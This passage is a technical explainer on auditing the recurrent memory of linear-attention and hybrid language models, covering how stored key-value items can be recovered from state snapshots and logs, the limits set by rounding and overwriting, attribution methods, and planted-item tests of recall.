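The sum is what the memory already returned at the new key, and adding it back reverses the subtraction. The first token has nothing before it, so $v_1=(1,0)$. For the second,

$$v_2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.6\\1\end{pmatrix}+0.6\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the value the token brought. With a decay gate of 0.9 at the second step, the joint readout gives (0.9, 0) and (−0.54, 1), and the formula again returns (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the model had read the old matrix before decay and the auditor assumed the opposite order, the second value would come out as (−0.06, 1).

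During training, Yang and colleagues convert values into pseudo-values by collecting a block's write strengths and key overlaps in a triangular matrix and inverting it. The auditor goes in the opposite direction, which is easier because it only requires multiplying by the uninverted matrix. The inverse in the joint readout is the difficult one to compute.

That inverse magnifies errors well before the number of keys reaches the key dimension. With random keys in 128 dimensions, an error in the matrix can grow roughly 3-fold when there are 64 keys and roughly 20-fold when there are 115. The growth may be worse with real keys. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) reports strongly correlated keys in the deep layers of Qwen3.5, and attributes the failure of a low-compute approximation of the triangular inverse to this correlation. The formula then divides by $\beta_t$ and $A_t$, so a value written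 at a strength of 0.1 has ten times the error of one written at full strength, and a hundred tokens of decay at 0.99 multiply the error by another 2.7.

Once more than $d_k$ tokens have been written, even a perfect copy of the matrix doesn't determine their values, because each row supplies only $d_k$ equations for n unknown numbers, one per token. If the example had a third token with key (0, 1), the keys would satisfy $0.6k_1-k_2+0.8k_3=0$. With no decay, adding 0.6a, −a and 0.8a to the three pseudo-values would then leave the matrix unchanged for any vector a. After 1,000 tokens, a 128-column head leaves at least 872 such independent combinations undetermined in every value coordinate. A ridge term picks one of the infinitely many answers that fit.

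With an earlier snapshot of the matrix, the auditor has to solve only for the tokens written since. The auditor decays the snapshot to the present, subtracts it from the current matrix, solves for the later tokens, and adds the snapshot's readout back in the last step. Some servers already keep the data this requires. *ReplaySSM* (2026), from Princeton and NVIDIA, stores a periodic checkpoint of the state and the inputs since then, so that the server doesn't have to rewrite the whole state at every token. It can also keep two checkpoints, a low-precision one for computing outputs and a more precise one for updates, which is the one an auditor should copy.

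### Repeated keys

When two tokens share exactly the same key, the matrix stores only the sum of their pseudo-values along that key, so no readout can separate them. A later delta-rule write at full strength (β = 1) erases the older value. At β = 0.9 a tenth of it remains, so if the two values are orthogonal and of equal length, the readout has a cosine of 0.99 with the newer value and 0.11 with the older one. An auditor who suspects a specific older value can test for what remains of it, but a general search would probably miss it among other interference.

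Even a complete log doesn't always trace content to a single token. In the earlier case, positions 40 and 900 produce the same key and value. If the second write's strength is lowered to 0.9, it still adds nothing, so the split by writes attributes everything to position 40. The split by values attributes a tenth to position 40 and nine tenths to position 900. Skipping the write at position 900 changes nothing, while skipping the one at position 40 lowers the readout by only a tenth, because the write at position 900 would then have stored the other nine tenths. Since either token was nearly enough by itself, an accurate report names both.

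### Old items and rounding

A log can also attribute content to a token whose contribution no longer exists in the stored numbers. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) explains that serving software computes each update in FP32 and then stores the result in the cache's own format. If that format is bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits, rounding erases any change smaller than about 1/512 of the stored number. With a gate of 0.99, an item shrinks to 1/512 of its original size after about 620 tokens. In FP32, the same item would last about 1,700 tokens before it became too small to affect an entry of its original size.

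Rounding can also make $A_i$ wrong. In a simulation with no new input, *Lost in Rounding* finds that bf16 storage stops decay when the head should lose less than about 0.2% per token. At one and a half times that rate, the state decays at 0.17 times the intended speed, and at twice that rate, it decays at 1.39 times the intended speed. An auditor who multiplies the logged gates would then underestimate some old items and overestimate others. Randomised rounding removes this bias, so the snapshot's records should include the rounding method as well as the format.

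### Keys bent by decay

KDA's per-channel gates change a stored key's direction as well as its length. If the channels of the example's second key, (0.6, 0.8), decay for ten tokens at 0.99 and 0.9 per token, the stored key becomes about (0.54, 0.28), which has a cosine of 0.90 with the original. The split by writes still holds if each key is replaced by its decayed version, and the joint readout has to use the decayed keys in its Gram matrix.

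Hatamizadeh and colleagues remove the decay from the equations by dividing each channel by its accumulated gate and rescaling the keys to match. This works for them within short blocks of tokens. After 100 tokens with a gate of 0.9, the accumulated gate would be about 0.000027, and dividing by it would magnify rounding error in that channel about 38,000 times.

### A position is not a source

Even a perfect split of the memory matrix into individual writes shows only the position where each write happened. The key and value at that position may already combine information from many earlier tokens. Above the first attention layer of a hybrid model, a value can contain information from anywhere in the text.

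Suppose a text gives a woman's name at position 40 and refers to her as "she" at position 900. An attention layer may copy the name into the vector at position 900, and a memory head above it may then write the name into memory at that position. The log correctly shows the write at position 900, but deleting "she" wouldn't remove the source of the name. Finding position 40 requires tracing the computation back through the lower layers, and the memory matrix can't help with that.

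### Replaying the log

With a complete log, the auditor can start from a zero matrix, repeat every update and compare the result with the snapshot. The comparison checks the log, the update formula, the order of the writes and the orientation of the matrix. Replaying the log does not read the memory, because the replayed matrix comes entirely from the log. Once the two matrices agree, the splits apply to the real matrix.

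The fields to log depend on the design. *SpecLA* (2026) lists keys, values and decay gates for gated linear attention, and keys, values and write strengths for DeltaNet; Gated DeltaNet needs all four fields.

The two matrices won't match exactly, because the order of additions affects rounding. *DeltaLog* (2026) is another serving method that rebuilds states from logged updates. Over runs of 128 tokens, its rebuilt states differed from step-by-step ones by a relative error of at most 0.0000008 for Gated DeltaNet and 0.00046 for KDA. These figures come from one implementation and short runs, so an auditor should measure the normal rounding difference on a known text of the same length.

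A larger difference can help locate the fault. If the log is missing one write, or has the wrong value or write strength for one token, the difference between the matrices is a single outer product, however many correct updates follow. Leaving the first token out of the example's replay produces a difference with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (0, 0). Its singular vectors give the directions of the missing pseudo-value, (1, 0), and the altered key, (0.8, −0.6). A wrong decay gate changes everything in the matrix at that moment, so it usually leaves a difference of much higher rank.

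A match between the replay and the snapshot doesn't verify logged writes that later writes have erased. If the log had the wrong value for the "three o'clock" token, the replay would still match the snapshot exactly, because a later full-strength write at the same key removed whatever was there. Heavy decay also hides errors in the older part of any log.

Running the updates backward from the snapshot could in principle expose those older contents, but it is rarely practical. Undoing a write of strength β requires dividing the part of the matrix along its key by 1 − β. At β = 0.9 this magnifies errors tenfold, and at β = 1 the write has erased the earlier content along that key, so it can't be recovered. Developers of inference software face the same problem in speculative decoding, where a faster model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. The server must then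 discard the writes of rejected tokens. *TreeWY* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the state being a lossy summary of everything before it. SpecLA keeps the logged factors for the proposed tokens, which take 128.5 KiB per layer for eight tokens, and applies only those for the tokens the main model accepts.

### Tracing a response back through the whole model

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes a model's response to the words of its prompt by following the computation through every layer. It requires the model's weights and the full prompt, and does not use a snapshot.

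They run the model twice on the same fixed response y. The first run has the original prompt $x_1$. In the second, $x_0$, an end-of-sequence token replaces every prompt token under study. The quantity to explain is the difference in log-probability,

$$\Delta F=\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid x_1,y_{<t})-\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid x_0,y_{<t})$$

DeltaTrace calculates a slope for each operation by dividing its change in output by its change in input between the two runs. Ordinary backpropagation would use slopes at a single point, which describe only very small changes. Passing DeltaTrace's slopes backward from the response to the prompt gives each token a positive or negative share, and the shares add up to ΔF.

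Gated DeltaNet complicates this because the memory, keys and gates all change between the runs and multiply one another. Suppose the first factor in a product goes from 2 to 5 and the second from 1 to 3, so the product rises from 2 to 15. Changing the first factor first attributes 3 of the increase to it and 10 to the second, while the opposite order gives 9 and 4. DeltaTrace computes the backward pass through each layer's memory with both assignments of old and new factors, then averages the results, giving 6 and 7 in this example. If only the values differ between the runs, and they are zero in the second, no product has more than one changing factor and the rule reduces to the split by values.

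Liang and colleagues tested the method on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks, using the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B, and compared the results with those of an earlier method, FlashTrace. Recall is the share of the known evidence that appears among the highest-ranked prompt tokens, except on HotpotQA, where it is the share of questions for which the method found every supporting fact. The deletion score measures how quickly the response becomes less likely as the top-ranked tokens are masked, and a lower score is better.

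| Task | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace | Deletion, FlashTrace | Deletion, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 keys | 52.9% | 71.9% | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Find 8 keys | 10.7% | 14.6% | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Find 2 values of one key | 60.5% | 83.5% | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Variable chain, 10 steps | 81.9% | 94.2% | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| HotpotQA | 58.3% | 95.8% | 0.215 | 0.147 |

DeltaTrace had higher recall on all 11 tasks with known evidence and a better deletion score on 9 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace had the better deletion score on all three tasks that required several keys and on the longest variable chain. On a second deletion measure, which also checks the size of the attributions, DeltaTrace did better on 12 of 13 tasks but clearly worse on the eight-key task, at 0.589 to 0.439.

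The recall results are more convincing than the deletion results, because the deletion test masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses to define its attributions, which may favour DeltaTrace. On the hybrid model, DeltaTrace was also compared only with FlashTrace. On Qwen3-8B, which has only attention layers, Liang and colleagues compared seven methods, and AttnLRP had slightly higher recall than DeltaTrace on HotpotQA (87.5% to 85.4%).

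The scores also cover the whole model, including its attention layers, so a correct attribution to a sentence doesn't show that any memory matrix stored it.

### Memories with separate slots

Much of the difficulty comes from storing every pair in the same entries. A single write to a 128-by-128 matrix usually changes all 16,384 of them. The memory in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) is also updated as the model reads, but it has 262,144 separate value rows. Each token selects eight rows by comparing its query with stored keys, and the update moves only those rows toward the next token's value.

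Tracing is much more direct when each memory slot can be matched to the token most recently stored in it. Zhao and Jones hid five six-digit numbers in about 4,000 tokens of text and had a small model process it four times. As the model generated the number 964876, they listed the eight most relevant slots in each of two layers, with the token most recently stored in each slot and the text around that token. Most slots pointed to the right digit in the right sentence. Some pointed to digits of the other hidden numbers or to unrelated words, but the model combined the slots and answered correctly.

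The slots contain vectors, so the names of the tokens still come from a record of the writes. That record is also inexact, because when several tokens in a block select the same slot, the model averages their updates but the display shows only one token. In the hidden-number tests, the whole text is one block. If the model used its slots evenly, 4,096 tokens would make about one selection for every eight slots, so most writes would have a slot to themselves. At 131,072 tokens, the longest text tested, the average slot would receive four tokens at once, and a single label couldn't describe its contents.

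Separate slots don't prevent overwriting either. When Zhao and Jones let the model adapt to six subject areas in turn, it often lost what it had gained on earlier ones. The traced example is a single case, without a measured rate of correct attributions. Adding the slots to a Gated DeltaNet model of 112 million parameters also cut its training speed by about two thirds. However, an auditor can inspect one slot without first separating it from everything else the model has read.

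## Checking a readout against known answers

A method that works algebraically may still fail on a real head. To measure how often it fails, an auditor can plant known pairs in a text and try to read them back from the snapshot.

### Planting pairs

A planted item is a sentence that links a name to a value, such as "Maren Tolvik keeps the spare key in the copper jar". The auditor should invent the names and draw the values at random from a fixed list, so that nobody can guess a value from general knowledge. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, show how much guessing can contribute. Their 340-million-parameter KDA model answered 42.7% of a set of trivia questions correctly with the supporting document and 15.1% without it.

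A test then takes five steps:

1. Write each text in two versions, one with the planted sentence and one with a different name and value in its place.
2. Vary the age of the item (the number of tokens since the write) separately from the load (the number of other facts in the text). Repeating one filler sentence adds age but little load, while putting extra facts before the planted sentence adds load but no age.
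3. Save a snapshot right after the planted sentence and another at the end, and log the keys, values, gates and write strengths.
4. Choose the heads, the readout method and the threshold on other texts. Then give the snapshots, in random order, to someone who doesn't have the answers.
5. Count the hits (planted pairs that the reader finds) and the false alarms (pairs that the reader reports but nobody planted).

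The pairs that nobody planted should include close associates of the planted words, as well as planted names combined with each other's values. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave two hybrid models a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then asked whether "sleep" was on it. When the models could use only their recurrent state, they often wrongly answered yes. They also accepted "sunlight" after a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", but rarely accepted unrelated words. These were the models' answers, not direct readouts, but similar keys could mislead an auditor in the same way.

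If the reader attaches a probability to each finding, the auditor should also check its calibration, meaning whether findings given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. An overall figure can hide large errors. Suppose 49 of 50 such findings about recent items are right, but only 31 of 50 about old items. The overall rate is 80%, but the stated confidence is too low for recent items and much too high for old ones. The auditor should therefore report results separately for each age and load.

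With 90 hits in 100 independent texts, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate is about 83% to 94%. Establishing a low false-alarm rate takes far more trials. If 3,000 independent trials produce no false alarms, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%.

### Why a low false-alarm rate may not be enough

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 10 false hits in a bank of 10,000 absent candidates. If the text also contains one true item, the false hits outnumber it about ten to one.

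Raising the threshold removes false hits but also loses true ones. The table assumes that scores for true and absent items are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the reader finds 90% of true items at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The bank contains one true item and 10,000 absent ones.

| False-alarm rate | Expected false hits | Chance of finding the true item | Share of hits that are true |
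|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 98% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 90% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 74% | 43% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 54% | 84% |

At the strictest threshold most hits are true, but the reader misses the item almost half the time. Shortening the candidate list helps more than tightening the threshold. With 20 candidates and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the expected number of false hits is 0.02. The last column would be lower if the text might contain none of the candidates, as is usual in a real audit. The auditor has to measure the false-alarm rate on the same kinds of candidates as in the real bank, for the reasons given with the null distribution.

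### Multi-query associative recall

Researchers who design these models use a more artificial test, multi-query associative recall (MQAR). The model reads a series of random key-value pairs, then has to produce the values for some of the keys when they appear again. After "A 6 B 3 C 7", for example, the correct continuation of "B" is "3". The model can't learn the pairs in training because they are random, and it can't succeed by keeping just one pair, since it faces several queries.

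*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MQAR to explain why several models without attention had solved earlier recall tests perfectly but predicted real text less well than transformers. On average, 82% of this gap came from tokens that completed a rare two-token phrase seen earlier in the same text, although these made up only 6.4% of all tokens. The earlier tests had been too easy because they used one query per sequence, always in the same position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens.

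Lindqvist and Orvieto used MQAR to measure how recall depends on state size. They trained small models in which half the vocabulary served as keys and half as values, and counted the correct answers. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a model with S state entries retrieved about S/32 pairs, so 1,024 entries gave about 32 pairs. With 32,768 tokens, additive models retrieved about S/36 pairs. Varying the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million, or the number of heads, made little difference as long as S stayed the same. Accuracy fell smoothly as they added pairs.

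They then tested whether the rule holds for a layer as large as those in their language models, with eight 128-by-128 heads and 131,072 entries. For this size, S/36 gives about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers on gradually longer lists, then gave each 4,096 pairs in a 16,000-token context. The DeltaNet layer retrieved 3,442 of them (84.0%) and the additive layer 3,018 (73.7%).

For one head of 16,384 entries, S/36 is about 455 pairs, while the rough random-model limit is about 840. But only a little more than half of the answers are right at that limit, so the random model gives around 500 correct answers, about a tenth more than the measured figure. Increasing the vocabulary from 4,096 possible values to 16,384 also has a similar effect on both, lowering the random-model limit by 14% and the measured figure by 11%.

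*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* gives a formula for the chance of a correct answer in a simplified additive model with n pairs and a vocabulary of V tokens. In the notation used here,

$$p\approx\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_k d_v}{a\,n+d_k}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function and a is about 5/4 for MQAR. For a 128-by-128 state and 32,768 tokens, the expected number of correct answers is never more than about 280. In the full nonlinear model, a fitted to about half that value, which raises the maximum to about 570. The measured 455 lies between the two.

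*Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) estimates a much lower capacity by comparing memory use. It equates a state with 128 rows to 64 tokens of ordinary attention, because 64 keys and 64 values take up the same space. But attention stores the full vectors, while a correct MQAR answer only requires enough information to pick one value from the list. Picking one of 16,384 values takes 14 bits, so S/36 associations amount to about 0.4 bits per state entry.

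An auditor who reads one head at a time may do much worse than these figures. If each of the eight heads stores all 4,096 pairs by additive writes at random keys, a readout from one head has a cosine of only about 0.17 with the right value. The auditor would have to add the scores from all eight heads to identify the right value.

Accuracy also depends on architecture and training. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained layers of the same size to copy 4,096 random tokens, the additive layer got 91.4% right, DeltaNet 90.4%, Gated DeltaNet 88.0% and KDA only 48.5%. After training, 43.7% of the key channels in the KDA layer lost half their content in less than one token. DeltaNet copied 87.6% of the first eighth of the sequence correctly and 92.9% of the last eighth, a smaller effect of age than the estimates for full-strength delta-rule writes at random keys would suggest. It had probably learned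 to write more weakly, or at keys that overlap less.

Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, criticise MQAR because its keys and values follow a regular rhythm, so it doesn't test whether a model can ignore irrelevant material. In their tests, which add distractors and irregular gaps, fast forgetting helped recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that models with decay gates learned more slowly on MQAR. Forgetting distractors is useful, but in MQAR any pair may be needed later. Planted items in ordinary text are therefore a better guide than MQAR to what an auditor will find.

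### Recall in ordinary language models

Training a layer specifically for recall shows what its state can hold, but ordinary language models retrieve much less. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained five models of about 340 million parameters on the same 15 billion tokens of web text, one with softmax attention and four with fixed-size states. They compared the models' losses on rare two-token phrases that had already occurred in the same text. The table gives each recurrent model's loss minus the softmax model's, in nats, so a positive number means a worse prediction. Gated linear attention (GLA) uses additive writes with a decay gate for each channel.

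| Token to predict | GLA | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that don't complete a repeated rare phrase | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| End of a repeated rare phrase, 1–511 tokens back | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| End of a repeated rare phrase, 512 or more tokens back | +0.56 | +0.46 | +0.39 | +0.33 |

At distances of 512 or more tokens, DeltaNet typically gave the correct token about 63% of the probability that the softmax model did. The gap was widest, at 0.52 to 0.85 nats, when a rare token reappeared at this distance after the same preceding token. When the preceding token was different, the gap was at most 0.20 nats. The recurrent models were therefore weakest at exact lookup over long distances, which is usually what an auditor wants from the matrix.

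State size doesn't explain this weakness. When the DeltaNet model had to repeat a passage of 4,096 tokens, it predicted about 50% of the tokens correctly, about the same as when it hadn't seen the passage. After fine-tuning on copying, the same model with the same state size reached 99.8%. Fine-tuning may change how the model writes as well as how it reads, so we can't tell whether the original model had stored the passage. But the result does mean that an auditor can't use S/36 to estimate how many facts an ordinary model's snapshot contains.

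### Three reasons for a miss

When the reader misses a planted item, the model may never have written it, later updates may have destroyed it, or it may still be in the matrix but the probe fails to find it. The log and the early snapshot help distinguish these cases.

| What went wrong | Readout at the exact key right after the write | Trace left in the final matrix |
|---|---|---|
| The model never wrote the item | Fails | None |
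| The item was written and then lost | Succeeds | Close to zero |
| The item is present but the probe misses it | Usually succeeds | Clearly above rounding error |

To test for a missing write, the auditor checks the pseudo-values at the planted tokens. If they are tiny in every head, and the matrix didn't already return the planted value at those keys, the model wrote almost nothing. Strengthening the write is a further test. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, did this with two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked for one person's phone number before showing the model a long phonebook, so the request identified the entry to keep in advance. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Marking the right entry with a single word more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

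Yarden and colleagues then copied the gate values for the number's ten digits from the marked run into the unmarked one. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked run, and copying the unmarked values into the marked run lowered it to the unmarked level. Multiplying the same gates by a large factor made recall nearly perfect, while shrinking them severely made it much worse. The models had enough room for the number but often failed to write it strongly. Mamba-2's gate controls both the write and the decay, so this test changes both at once. In Gated DeltaNet, the auditor can raise the write strength β without changing the decay gate.

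To test whether an item has been lost, the auditor calculates its remaining trace from the log. This trace is $u_i\tilde k_i^\top$, the token's pseudo-value times its key as altered by all later updates, as in the earlier calculation for skipping a write. If the trace is no larger than rounding error, no probe can recover the item from that head. Comparing the final snapshots of the two versions of the text is less reliable, because a different planted sentence can also change the keys and values of later tokens.

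In the two-item example with a decay gate of 0.9, the first item is present but hard to find. Its direct readout, (0.576, 0.6), is slightly closer to the second value than to the first, so a nearest-neighbour search counts as a miss. But the log gives a remaining trace of

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.576&-0.432\end{pmatrix}$$

whose length is 0.72, so nearly three quarters of the item's original size remains. The altered key points along (0.8, −0.6), and reading there gives

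$$\begin{pmatrix}0.576&-0.432\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.72\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

which has exactly the direction of the first value. The probe caused the miss.

On a real head, the auditor can try the candidate key, the exact logged key and the altered key. If only the candidate key fails, the key bank needs better examples. If the exact key also fails but the altered one succeeds, later writes have moved the item. The auditor can also train a classifier to look for traces that none of these keys isolates. Yarden and colleagues trained one on the entire state to identify which of 20 professions the text had assigned to the target person. It succeeded more often, and in earlier layers, when the text marked the target.

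### What the model's own answers can establish

Asking the model is an easy test, but a wrong answer doesn't mean the information is gone. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in a set of trivia documents with random words. Their KDA model gave the substitute word 14.4% of the time when they asked the original question, but 60.3% when they prompted it with the four words before the answer in the document. The document was the same both times, so the information must often have been available when the model failed to answer the question.

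One wrong token can also make a long answer count as wrong. Another KDA model, trained with extra practice in recall, was asked for numbers hidden in natural text. It gave the complete number 99% of the time in texts of 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. When given the correct earlier tokens of each answer, it predicted 100%, 95% and 100% of the tokens correctly at those lengths. The poor result at 4,000 tokens was therefore mostly a failure to produce the whole answer. An auditor should try several prompts and record the probability of each correct token before concluding that the model can't retrieve an item.

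Conversely, the auditor may recover an item that the model never uses. The model's queries may not align with the stored key, or its output gate or later layers may suppress what it reads. To test for use, the auditor can subtract the item's trace from the matrix, let the model answer, and then repeat the test with an unrelated trace of the same size. If removing the item's trace lowers the probability of the correct answer clearly more than removing the unrelated one, that is evidence that the model used the item. If the probability doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, since another head or an attention layer may hold the same information.

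### Ruling out the attention layers

In a hybrid model, a correct answer doesn't confirm a readout from a memory matrix, because the answer may come from the attention cache. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which long-range recall depended mainly on a few attention layers.

The simplest way to separate the contributions of the attention cache and the recurrent state is to process the text, delete one of them, and then ask the question. Afendulev and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.5-4B, whose recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, and on Falcon-H1-3B, whose recurrent layers use Mamba. With only the attention cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up dictionary entries and list items. With only the recurrent state, accuracy was zero, even for short lists. But when the text told the models to answer in a certain language, the recurrent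 state alone preserved 70% to 80% of their normal success at doing so, while the attention cache alone preserved about 1%.

Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a state that never occurred in training, which could cause some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from a second text, which had different dictionary values and asked for a different language. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the value from the first text, in the language requested by the second.

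An auditor can use the same swap for planted items, but has to design the texts carefully. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear-attention layers of hybrid models compute the query that the attention layers use for lookup. Changing the recurrent state could therefore change the answer by redirecting the lookup to a different entry in the attention cache, even though the state didn't contain the answer.

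Two texts that differ only in the planted value can show whether an answer came from the recurrent state or the attention cache. Suppose the text that supplies the attention cache contains "copper", the text that supplies the recurrent state contains "velvet", and neither contains the other word. If the model answers "velvet" much more often than it does when both parts come from the "copper" text, the value came through the recurrent state. If it answers "copper", it used the attention cache. If it gives some other value from the "copper" text, the state has probably redirected the lookup.

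The matrices may contain a trace of "velvet" even when the model answers "copper". Afendulev and colleagues likewise note that their results concern what each part of the memory contributes to the answer, not everything it contains. A direct readout, which doesn't involve the attention cache, could still find the planted value in a matrix that contributed nothing to the model's answer.
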